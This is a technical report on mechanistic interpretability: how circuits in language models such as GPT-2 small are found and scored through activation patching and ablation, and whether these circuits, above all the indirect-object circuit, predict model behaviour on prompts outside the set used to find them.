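# Whether circuits found on narrow sets of prompts predict what a network does on other inputs

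## What a circuit is and how it is tested

A neural network computes its output using a very large set of numbers, called weights, that come from training rather than from a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to work out what procedure a trained network follows, and much of it studies circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out one task, such as finishing a sentence with the right name or adding two numbers.

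Such an account could be useful to people who have to bargain with an AI agent. Suppose an agent has committed to act in a stated way if a stated situation arises, and a buyer will rely on that commitment. The agent's owner lets the buyer inspect the weights. The buyer can then look for the circuit behind the promised conduct and test it, but only on inputs that somebody has thought of. These will mostly be familiar bargaining situations, while the commitment also covers situations that nobody has tried. The value of the inspection therefore depends on whether a circuit found on a narrow set of prompts predicts what the network does on other inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that this technique, the one researchers most often use to find circuits, "does not make statements for model behaviour outside these specific distributions",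 meaning the sets of prompts in the experiment, so any wider claim needs separate evidence.

### The parts of a language model

The language models in this report are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds to these numbers. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares it to a shared memory, since each component reads from it and adds to it without erasing what earlier components wrote.

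Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers do this reading and writing. An attention head copies information from some positions in the text to others. For example, a head at the last word of a sentence may copy a name from the beginning. An MLP layer transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely continuation.

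Because the contributions add up, any component's output can reach every later component. A researcher can therefore draw the network as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output enters another's input. A circuit is a small piece of this graph. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that appears in much of this literature, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in its graph.

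### The discovery set

To find a circuit, researchers need many prompts on which the network performs the task, usually made from templates. The best-known case is indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, wrote 15 sentence frames and filled the slots with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of the resulting sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the researchers traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. The prompts on which a circuit was found are its discovery set. Each prompt also needs a "corrupted" partner that changes the information the task depends on. For some of their experiments, Wang and colleagues kept the sentence frame but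 used three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and there was no correct completion.

Careful studies hold some prompts back for testing. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, search for each circuit on 600 prompts and test it on 200 others of the same kind. This guards against circuits that fit only certain names, but against few other failures. In MIB, a public benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) assess generalisation on the indirect object identification (IOI) task with a private test set that has new names and objects but keeps the same task. Here, an input counts as off distribution when it is of a kind that the discovery set did not contain.

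### Activation patching on one pair of sentences

Take as the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt is the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, where the answer is "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the network:

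1. Run the clean prompt and save the activity of every component.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activity of one component, say a single attention head, with its saved activity from the clean run.

If the output of the last run moves towards "Mary", that head carries information that distinguishes the two sentences. The researcher then repeats the last step for every other component.

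The usual measure is the logit difference, the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one. In an invented example, the clean run gives "Mary" 15 and "John" 12, a logit difference of 3. The corrupted run gives −3, and the patched run gives 0. The patch moves the logit difference by 3 of the 6 points between the clean and corrupted runs, so its effect is 0.5. On real IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the other. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this measure to raw probabilities, partly because a component that raises both names' scores equally doesn't change it.

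Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds components that deal with which leader it is, but not whatever makes the model produce a country, because that is the same in both runs.

Patching in only one direction can miss part of a circuit. Copying clean activity into a corrupted run shows which components are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying corrupted activity into a clean run shows which are necessary to keep it. Suppose the answer requires two components, A and B, together. Restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone destroys the answer. If either component is enough by itself, restoring A brings the answer back, but corrupting A has no effect because B still produces the answer.

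Patching 32,491 edges one by one is slow, so most recent work estimates their effects with gradients. Hanna and colleagues' method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), scores all edges together from a few runs, and the researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that contain 1–2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of the model's performance.

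### Testing the circuit by removing everything else

A list of important components is only a hypothesis. The standard test runs the network on clean prompts and ablates every component outside the circuit, which means replacing that component's activity to remove its contribution. There are three common replacements.

Zero ablation sets a component's activity to zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as a constant, and they found the results noisy. Mean ablation replaces the activity with the component's average over a reference set, in their case the three-name sentences. This removes what varies across the set (which name) and keeps what is constant (that a name comes next). Resample ablation uses the component's activity on one other prompt, usually the corrupted partner. This is activation patching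 applied to everything outside the circuit at once. It keeps what the two prompts have in common but also introduces details specific to the other prompt.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone then reproduces the full model's behaviour. As a plain ratio it is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the model's. The IOI circuit fell short of the model's 3.56 by 0.46, so its faithfulness is 3.10/3.56, or 0.87. The normalised form, which Mueller and colleagues and Rai and colleagues use, first subtracts what the network does with every component ablated:

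faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated network 1, the plain ratio is 0.75 and the normalised score is 2/3, about 0.67. If the fully ablated network instead scores −4, as it might when the ablation uses a swapped-name sentence, and the circuit still scores 3, the normalised score is 7/8, or 0.875. The ideal for both measures is 1. A score above 1 is not better, because it means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, perhaps because the researchers left out components that weaken that preference. A high score is also of little use without the circuit's size, because the whole network has a faithfulness of exactly 1 on every input.

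Edge overlap compares two circuits as sets of connections and ignores what they do. It is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, also known as the Jaccard index. Two circuits of 100 edges with 60 in common have 140 distinct edges, so their overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. Whether that is high depends on how much unrelated circuits overlap. Hanna and colleagues found edge overlaps of only 0.05 to 0.15 between the circuits for most pairs of different tasks in GPT-2 small. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares whole components instead of edges and reports a higher average overlap of 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks, but only 0.23 between the circuits that EAP-IG and a rival method found for the same task.

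### Why the score depends on the ablation

The choice among methods makes a large difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that anyone who ablates a circuit has to make, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, which replacement value to use, and whether to ablate at all positions in the sentence or only some. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

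Miller and colleagues then varied the test on the published IOI circuit. The original faithfulness score of 87% came from mean ablation of nodes, with the circuit's heads kept only at the word positions where the circuit uses them. When they ablated edges instead, the median score went well over 100%, which is awkward because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation (clearly for nodes, less certainly for edges), and ablating at every position lowered the scores further. Faithfulness also rose with the number of three-name sentences used to compute the averages.

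The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher figures. For example, if the model scored 4 and 0.1 on two prompts and the circuit scored 3 and 1, the ratio of the averages would be 0.98, but the average of the two ratios, 0.75 and 10, would be about 5.4. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, therefore attribute many of the extreme scores on single prompts to how the measure is defined rather than to defects in the circuit.

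In a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays, measured accuracy depended almost entirely on the replacement value. Mean ablation of the whole network gives accuracy near 33%, the rate of random guessing. Resample ablation gives 0% for both the ablated network and the circuit, because the replacement activations always come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and push the output towards that sport. Miller and colleagues note that the circuit's discoverers wanted only to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this result does not refute them.

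Miller and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that a set of prompts has no correct circuit until somebody fixes the ablation method and the metric. They support it with a toy model whose workings are fully known because a tool named Tracr compiled it from a short program. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge runs from the input to an attention head, which uses it only to get each character's position in the sequence. Positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, the model works as before, and the edge is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the information and the model fails, so the edge is included. Both results are correct for the same network and prompts. Arthur Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation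 circuit, although the methods searched with resample ablation or an approximation to it, and none recovered the circuit perfectly. All three did once Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit based on the same kind of ablation as the search and had every method ablate edges.

The choice of ablation is not arbitrary, because it determines which part of the behaviour the circuit has to account for. Zero ablation suits someone who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name. Mean ablation suits someone who takes that for granted and wants to know how the model picks the name. Mueller and colleagues accept this point, so their benchmark fixes the corrupted partner of every prompt. If the buyer with access to the weights tests a circuit by mean ablation over a set of bargaining prompts, the test leaves everything constant across those prompts in place and unexamined.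 This may include whatever makes the agent treat the situation as a bargain, which could be the part that changes in an unfamiliar situation.

Later work supports the finding that results depend on the test method, with an exception. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits in models with at least 410 million parameters keep 35–90% accuracy under zero ablation if all outgoing connections of the chosen components stay intact, but at most 0.5% if only the chosen edges do. In contrast, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a way to find backup heads in the IOI circuit, which take over when other heads fail. It scores between 0.94 and 0.97 out of 1 under four kinds of replacement, while ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scores between 0.60 and 0.75. Some findings about a circuit can thus hold when the method changes, but researchers have to check whether they do.

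### Four meanings of "the circuit generalises"

Researchers who test a circuit on inputs other than the prompts used to find it use the same words for at least four different claims.

1. The isolated circuit still matches the full model. This is the transfer test: run a circuit found on one kind of input on another kind, and measure its faithfulness there. Rai and colleagues compare the result with that of a circuit discovered on the new inputs, and count a failure only if the shortfall exceeds the noise in the scores.
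2. The algorithm ascribed to the circuit still gives the model's answer. For IOI the algorithm is to list the names, strike out any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Anyone can apply this to a new sentence with pencil and paper and compare the outcome with the model's.
3. A fresh search on the new inputs finds the same components. The measure is edge overlap, or overlap of nodes.
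4. The circuit's engagement predicts whether the model succeeds. Engagement is how strongly the known circuit contributes to the answer on a given input. One could estimate it, for instance, by ablating the circuit on that input and recording how far the logit difference falls. The claim holds if the model tends to be right where engagement is high and wrong where it is low.

Two circuits can share many components even when one works poorly on the other's task. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming the category of a thing ("diamonds, and other" leads to "gems") with one for naming the country of a capital city. Their node overlap is 0.58. The category circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Node overlap is symmetric, so it cannot show this difference, which probably arises partly because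 the category circuit is much larger.

High faithfulness also doesn't guarantee that a circuit implements a single algorithm. Rai and colleagues ran one search on a mixture of addition problems and prompts about which object is in which box. Circuits found separately for these two tasks each fail on the other task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit found on the mixture had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Most of its edges came from one or the other of the separate circuits, so it seems to combine two mechanisms. Someone who saw only the two scores might well have mistaken it for one mechanism that generalises.

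The claims also differ in how useful they are for predicting what the model will do on a new prompt. Measuring faithfulness requires running the full model on the prompt, which already shows what the model does. Measuring engagement also requires a run on that prompt, though it may help researchers judge an answer whose correctness nobody can check directly. Only the claim about the algorithm gives a prediction before any part of the network has run, and it is also the claim that an unforeseen input can most clearly contradict.

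## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small when both names are repeated

Wang and colleagues described an explicit algorithm for their indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, so anyone can test GPT-2 small on sentences where the algorithm should fail, as they briefly did themselves. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, went further and also ran the isolated circuit on such sentences. They concluded that the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well". Their results support this for the circuit's components, but not for its output or its algorithm.

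### The algorithm and its 26 heads

The three-step algorithm completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" by listing the names (John, Mary, John), removing the repeated one and outputting Mary.

John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something. Researchers abbreviate these to S and IO and number the occurrences, so S2 is the second "John".

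The circuit's 26 attention heads fall into seven types. A head "attends" to a word when much of what it copies comes from that word's position. A head's label gives its layer and then its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

| Type | Heads | Where the head acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after the first "John" | copies information about "John" onto the next word |
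| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | attends to the first "John" and marks the name as a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | does the same by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last word | attends to the second "John" and steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last word | copies the name it attends to into the output |
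| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last word | lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last word | helps to replace the name movers if someone removes them |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. This form of activation patching changes what one head sends to one later component while the other heads keep their original activity. The replacement activity came from the three-name sentences. The heads with the largest direct effect in favour of "Mary" were the three name movers, which on average gave 59% of their attention to that name. To check that these heads copy names generally, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than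 20% for an average head.

The next step back led to the S-Inhibition heads, which influence where the name movers attend. Their output carries two signals, one for which name is the repeat and one for where that name first occurred. The researchers separated the two by patching in the heads' output from sentences in which one or both signals had changed. The results fit a simple formula, with an average error of 7% of the original score:

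logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when it points to Mary instead of John. The name signal counts as 0 when it refers to an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary" before the reversal.

Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that the position signal depends on whether the repeated name comes after "and". Wang and colleagues had expected it to be mostly the distance between the two occurrences of "John". All 15 of the original sentence frames join the two names with "and", so the mechanism relies on a regularity of the templates that isn't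 part of the three-step algorithm.

### Tests on the original sentence frames

Faithfulness, on which the circuit scored 0.87, was one of three tests. It can miss redundant parts. When the researchers removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup name movers took over their role.

The researchers therefore tested completeness by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and comparing the two scores. If a model has two copies of a mechanism and the proposed circuit includes only one, removing that copy disables the mechanism in the circuit but not in the model, so the scores differ. For the IOI circuit, the gaps were small when the researchers removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one type. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's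 original score of 3.56. These sets mixed heads of different types, and the researchers could not tell from them what the circuit lacked.

The minimality test checks for heads that the circuit doesn't need. A head passes if, after some set of other heads is removed, removing that head as well changes the circuit's score. For example, the circuit scored 1.05 without duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 0.10, and 0.60 when head 3.0 was also removed. All 26 heads passed, though some changed the score by little more than 1% of the model's logit difference.

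A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, but removing random sets of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. The second and third tests therefore add information to the first. However, all three used prompts from the same 15 frames, so they can't show whether the circuit describes what the model does with other sentences. The researchers also left every MLP layer in place, so they tested the 26 heads together with all the MLPs.

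"Interpretability in the Wild" tests the full model on one kind of new prompt. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the circuit finds the answer, "Mary", by detecting that "John" is repeated. The test repeats "Mary" too, by adding a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence. The average logit difference between the correct and incorrect names fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the incorrect name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence contained "John" instead, the logit difference was 3.64 and the model preferred the incorrect name on only 0.4% of prompts, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the drop.

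The researchers successfully used the circuit to predict which change would hurt the model, though they pointed out that with enough effort they could have found such sentences without it. They also noticed that the S-Inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". This pattern could not occur in their original prompts, and their analysis did not cover it.

### What the algorithm predicts for the new prompts

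Nainani and colleagues studied the question using two variants of the ordinary prompt, and generated 200 prompts of each from their own templates. The algorithm is easy to work through by hand on these prompts.

- **Base IOI** is the ordinary prompt, on which the algorithm outputs Mary.
- **DoubleIO** inserts "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". The names are now John, Mary, Mary, John. Both are repeats, so the algorithm removes both and has nothing to output.
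- **TripleIO** inserts "Mary sat on a bench" as well. The names are John, Mary, Mary, Mary, John, and again nothing remains.

For TripleIO, Nainani and colleagues use a slightly different version of the algorithm, which removes the name that occurs most often. This version removes Mary and wrongly outputs John. On DoubleIO, the two names tie under this version. Neither version outputs "Mary" for either variant.

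Wang and colleagues also describe the task as predicting the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, and this rule does give "Mary" on all three prompts. On their original frames it always agrees with the three-step algorithm, because the subject of the last clause is always the only repeated name. The model's answers on those frames therefore can't show which rule its behaviour follows. Prompts that also repeat "Mary" can, because the two rules no longer agree.

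Nainani and colleagues measured the average logit difference for the original circuit, with everything outside it mean-ablated, and for the full model:

| Prompts | Original circuit | Full model | Faithfulness (circuit / model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base IOI | 3.119 | 3.484 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.722 | 2.118 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3.174 | 1.227 | 2.586 |

Exponentiating a logit difference gives the odds. For the model on DoubleIO, e^2.118 is about 8.3, so "Mary" is 8.3 times as probable as "John". If these were the only two options, "Mary" would have a probability of 8.3/9.3, or about 89%. The same calculation for TripleIO gives 77% for the model and 96% for the circuit. These percentages describe a prompt with the average logit difference, not the share of prompts that the model gets right. On ordinary prompts, the average difference of 3.55 converts to 97%, but the model prefers the right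 name on 99.3% of them.

On DoubleIO, the full model still gives "Mary" a higher logit than the other name, but the difference shrinks with each additional mention of "Mary". Neither rule fits this well. If the model only removed repeated names, the difference should be near zero. If it only ruled out the subject of the last clause, the additional mentions should have no effect.

The circuit's score hardly changes from the ordinary prompts, falling somewhat on DoubleIO and rising slightly on TripleIO. Nainani and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on both variants. The isolated circuit thus performs better than the model it is supposed to explain, even though its algorithm does not determine an answer for these sentences.

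Faithfulness rose from 0.895 to 2.586 under the same scoring method, so the change in sentences must account for the rise. Changing the method can also raise scores, and Miller and colleagues obtained scores well above 1 on ordinary IOI prompts just by ablating edges instead of nodes. The rise here has to do with what the ablation removes when the sentence contains a second repeated name.

### How the test gives the circuit the answer

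Nainani and colleagues call the explanation "S2 Hacking", after the second occurrence of the subject. On a DoubleIO prompt it works as follows:

1. The circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John". On ordinary prompts this loses almost nothing, because no other name occurs twice.
2. In the full model, the same heads also act at the second "Mary" and mark her name as a repeat.
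3. The test ablates everything outside the circuit. This includes the activity of those heads at the second "Mary", which the test replaces with an average. Their activity at the second "John" stays.
4. The S-Inhibition heads now receive a usable mark for only one of the two repeated names. They steer the name movers away from "John".
5. The name movers copy "Mary", which is the right answer.

To run this test, the researcher has to specify which word in each new sentence counts as S2. On ordinary prompts, the researcher could define S2 as either the repeated name or the subject of the last clause. On DoubleIO, only the second definition picks out a single name, and that name is always the wrong answer. The test keeps the route from S2 and cuts the one from the second "Mary", so it supplies the information about which name to avoid, whereas the full model has to choose between two repeated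 names. Miller and colleagues argued that the ablation method partly determines the task a circuit has to perform, and here it makes the task much easier.

The heads' attention fits this explanation. Nainani and colleagues divided each head's attention to the word that favours the right answer by its attention to the word that favours the wrong one. For an S-Inhibition head, these words are the second "John" and the second "Mary", because the head suppresses the name it attends to. Head 8.6 attends about equally to both in the full model (a ratio close to 1), but its ratio is above 2 in the isolated circuit. Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, which come earlier in the network, also have ratios near 1 in the full model and clearly higher ones in the circuit.

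Several other heads behave much the same in the full model and the circuit. S-Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to the second "John" in both, though more strongly in the circuit. This attention to "John" probably helps explain why the model still tends to answer "Mary". Induction head 5.8 attends more to the second "Mary" in both, which works against the right answer.

Nainani and colleagues also restored edges that the test had cut, which gives evidence about the cause that attention patterns alone could not. Adding 10 edges connecting the second "Mary" to the previous-token and duplicate-token heads lowered the circuit's score on DoubleIO from 2.722 to 1.621. Adding edges from the first "Mary" had little effect, and adding edges from other words moved the circuit further from the full model. On TripleIO, they added another 10 edges for the third "Mary", and the score fell from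 3.174 to 0.974. The isolated circuit had scored so high because it lacked information that makes the task harder for the full model.

The ablation removes most of what is new about the prompts, which also weakens another of their arguments. They report that most heads in the isolated circuit attend to the same places on the new prompts as on ordinary ones, typically within 0.05, and infer that the heads keep their functions. In the full model, the attention of several heads changed more, especially that of the name movers, which produce the answer.

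### Searching again on the new prompts

Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching to find which components the full model uses for the two variants. They measured the effect of every head, not only the 26 in the original circuit. The same name movers had the largest direct effects on the output, and no other head had a large enough effect to count as a new name mover. The same four S-Inhibition heads had the largest effects on the name movers.

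The earlier heads were also the same, but they now detected repeated names at two places. From the second "John" they pushed the answer towards "Mary", as before, and from the second "Mary" they pushed it towards "John". The S-Inhibition heads therefore received conflicting signals, which explains why repeating "Mary" weakens the model's preference for that name.

The circuits for both variants contain all 26 original heads. The original circuit has 110 edges, the DoubleIO circuit 120 and the TripleIO circuit 130. The new circuits keep all the original edges, so the edge overlaps are 92% (110/120) and 85% (110/130). Both are far above the 5% to 15% that Hanna and colleagues usually found between circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 small, although they used a different search method and a much finer graph.

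These percentages partly reflect how Nainani and colleagues built the new circuits. They added edges to the original circuit, so the new circuits contained every original edge from the start. A search that began without the original circuit might have left out some of the 110 edges or found others. The path patching is stronger evidence for reuse, because it covered all the heads in the model and could have revealed new ones.

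The new circuits also match the model better on TripleIO than on DoubleIO. On TripleIO, the original circuit was too high by 1.95 and the new one is too low by 0.25. The improvement is small on DoubleIO, where the original was too high by 0.60 and the new one is too low by 0.50. The new circuit's faithfulness on DoubleIO is 0.77, further from 1 than the original circuit's 0.895 on ordinary prompts. The new circuit therefore seems to be missing something that helps the model answer "Mary" on DoubleIO prompts.

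Nainani and colleagues also don't give an algorithm for how the new circuits determine which of two repeated names the model predicts, and they leave a fuller account to later work. They suggest that previous-token head 2.2 is an important decision point. It gives about 0.57 of its attention to the name that comes first in the sentence and about 0.27 to the other, and the model does better when "Mary" comes first.

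### In which sense the circuit generalises

There is good evidence here that a fresh search finds the same components. The circuits for the variants use the same heads, with a few more connections. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that all the components of the IOI circuit are also active in the larger GPT-2 medium, and describes part of the circuit as a more general procedure for copying from a list of options. If that is right, it is not surprising that GPT-2 small uses the same heads when the list of names changes. The reuse of heads across variants is the part of Nainani and colleagues' evidence that justifies their claim that the circuit generalises surprisingly well.

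The isolated circuit, however, does not transfer to TripleIO, where its logit difference is more than two and a half times the model's. It does better at predicting which name the model prefers, because both usually choose "Mary". But a circuit that almost always chooses "Mary" will be wrong on nearly every prompt where the model chooses "John". The circuit has a similar weakness on ordinary IOI prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that, under mean ablation, it reproduces only about 15% of the model's errors there.

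An error in this direction would be especially bad for the buyer who inspects an agent's weights. Suppose the buyer isolates the circuit behind a promised behaviour and runs it on an unfamiliar case. If the ablation removes whatever in the new case makes the agent depart from that behaviour, the circuit will show the behaviour more reliably than the agent does. The buyer could detect the problem from a score above 1, but only by also running the full agent on that case.

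It is less clear whether the circuit's engagement predicts the model's success, because Nainani and colleagues did not compare the two prompt by prompt. On average, the name movers mattered as much on the variants as on ordinary prompts, but the model's preference for the right name fell by 39% on DoubleIO and 65% on TripleIO. A measure of how strongly these heads contribute would therefore have missed most of the decline. A better measure might compare the signal from the second "John" with the signal from the second "Mary", since these push in opposite directions. But a researcher would only know to separate them after seeing what happens when both names are repeated.

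The stated algorithm fails most clearly, since it has no output for either variant. The version that removes the most frequent name predicts "John" on TripleIO, where the model prefers "Mary". The algorithm's central idea still has some predictive value, because it led Wang and colleagues to correctly expect that repeating "Mary" would hurt the model's performance and repeating "John" would not.

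One could repair the algorithm by having it suppress every repeated name to some degree and output the name it suppresses less. This fits the heads' behaviour, but it doesn't predict an answer unless we specify how strongly each repetition counts. That strength seems to depend on details of the sentence. Wang and colleagues' adversarial prompts have nearly the same structure as Nainani and colleagues' DoubleIO prompts, with one extra sentence about Mary, yet the model's average logit difference was 1.23 on the adversarial prompts and 2.118 on DoubleIO.

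## The worst inputs within the original task

Sentences that repeat both names are a different kind of input from those on which Wang and colleagues found the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, so a failure on them need not count against the circuit on its own task. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) challenges circuits more directly by searching within the original tasks for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's.

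The tests covered the IOI circuit and two others. The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a two-digit number above 94. The docstring circuit is in a four-layer model with attention heads but no MLP layers. Given a Python function whose docstring (a description in plain words) has covered only some of the parameters, the circuit predicts the name of the next one.

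### A million pairs of prompts

For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso generated 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts and ran the circuit on all one million pairs. They used resample ablation on every edge outside the circuit.

They compared the outputs by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL divergence = sum over all tokens t of M(t) × ln(M(t) / C(t))

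M(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, and C(t) is the circuit's probability for it. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. If the model gives "Mary" 0.9 and "the" 0.1, while the circuit gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. When the model is nearly certain of one token, the divergence is roughly minus the logarithm of the circuit's probability for that token. In that case, a value of 1 means the circuit gives the token about 37%, a value of 5 means about 0.7%, and a value of 9 means about 0.01%. The logit difference compares only two names, but KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it also increases when the circuit predicts "them" where the model predicts a name.

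Earlier tests paired the prompts more narrowly. In IOI, the corrupted sentence kept the place and the object and changed only the names. In the main experiment, a sentence about a basketball in a house could be paired with one about a drink in a garden. The researchers argue that replacing places and objects should not matter, because the published explanation of the IOI circuit doesn't mention them. They also ran a second test on a million pairs per task, matched in the original way.

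| Circuit | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| IOI | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

How prompts are paired greatly affects even the averages. For IOI, the mean is almost nine times as high when any two prompts can form a pair. This could be evidence that components outside the circuit carry information about objects and places that affects the answer. Matched pairs are still the fairer test of the original claim, because the circuit's discoverers never tested the circuit with arbitrary pairs and, as Miller and colleagues argued, the ablation partly determines the task.

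They are also the safer evidence because one of the results listed for the unrestricted pairs is inconsistent. The table lists a divergence of 13.35 for a sentence in which Justin gives a kiss to Erica, which would mean the circuit gives "Erica" a probability of around one in a million. The same row shows "Erica" as the circuit's most likely output, so at least one of these entries must be wrong.

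On matched pairs, the IOI circuit usually does well, but its worst result is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. The sentences involved look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob "had a lot of fun at the house" and Jacob gave a necklace to somebody. The model correctly ranks "Stephen" first, with a logit 3.3 above the next token, while the circuit ranks "Jacob" first by 6.5. An average over the whole set hides such cases because they are rare.

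### Patterns in the failures

The greater-than circuit has the mildest failures, and the researchers could explain them. Its corrupted prompts always contain a year ending in 01, which permits almost any two-digit completion. A clean prompt with 1694 permits only five completions, from 95 to 99. If the model spread its probability evenly over the permitted numbers, the divergence between its outputs on the two prompts would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0. For a year ending in 20, it would be ln(98/79), or about 0.2. Years late in a century should therefore produce the worst scores, and they do in the unrestricted test. Even in the ten worst pairs, the circuit's most likely number is the same as the model's.

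The worst matched pairs for this circuit show a different and smaller discrepancy. After "The sanctions lasted from the year 1520 to 15", the model's top prediction is 30 and the circuit's is 21. Both are correct, but the circuit seems to leave out whatever makes the model more likely to predict round numbers.

In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst unrestricted pairs share one corrupted prompt, a function whose parameters include "file", "filename" and "files". In all seven, the circuit's top prediction is "file", although that word does not occur in the clean prompt. The word can only have come through the ablated components, so some components outside the circuit must strongly influence which parameter name the model outputs. With matched pairs, the circuit more often repeats a parameter that the docstring has already described. The researchers could not confirm any general explanation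 for which docstring prompts the circuit fails on.

For IOI, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point to romantic objects. The dataset has only eight objects (ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack), and "kiss" or "necklace" appears in six of the ten worst unrestricted pairs. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the six pairs contain only three different clean prompts, one of them four times, and the other four pairs involve a basketball. In all ten pairs, the recipient has a woman's name and the three names in the corrupted prompt are usually men's, so the gender of the names might matter as much as the gift.

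The researchers also grouped the full million pairs by object. In the highest percentiles, the circuit did especially badly on pairs with "kiss" and "necklace", though it also did badly on some other objects and combinations of object and place. With 1,000 clean prompts and eight objects, each object appears in only about 125 clean prompts, so a few unusual prompts could account for an extreme percentile.

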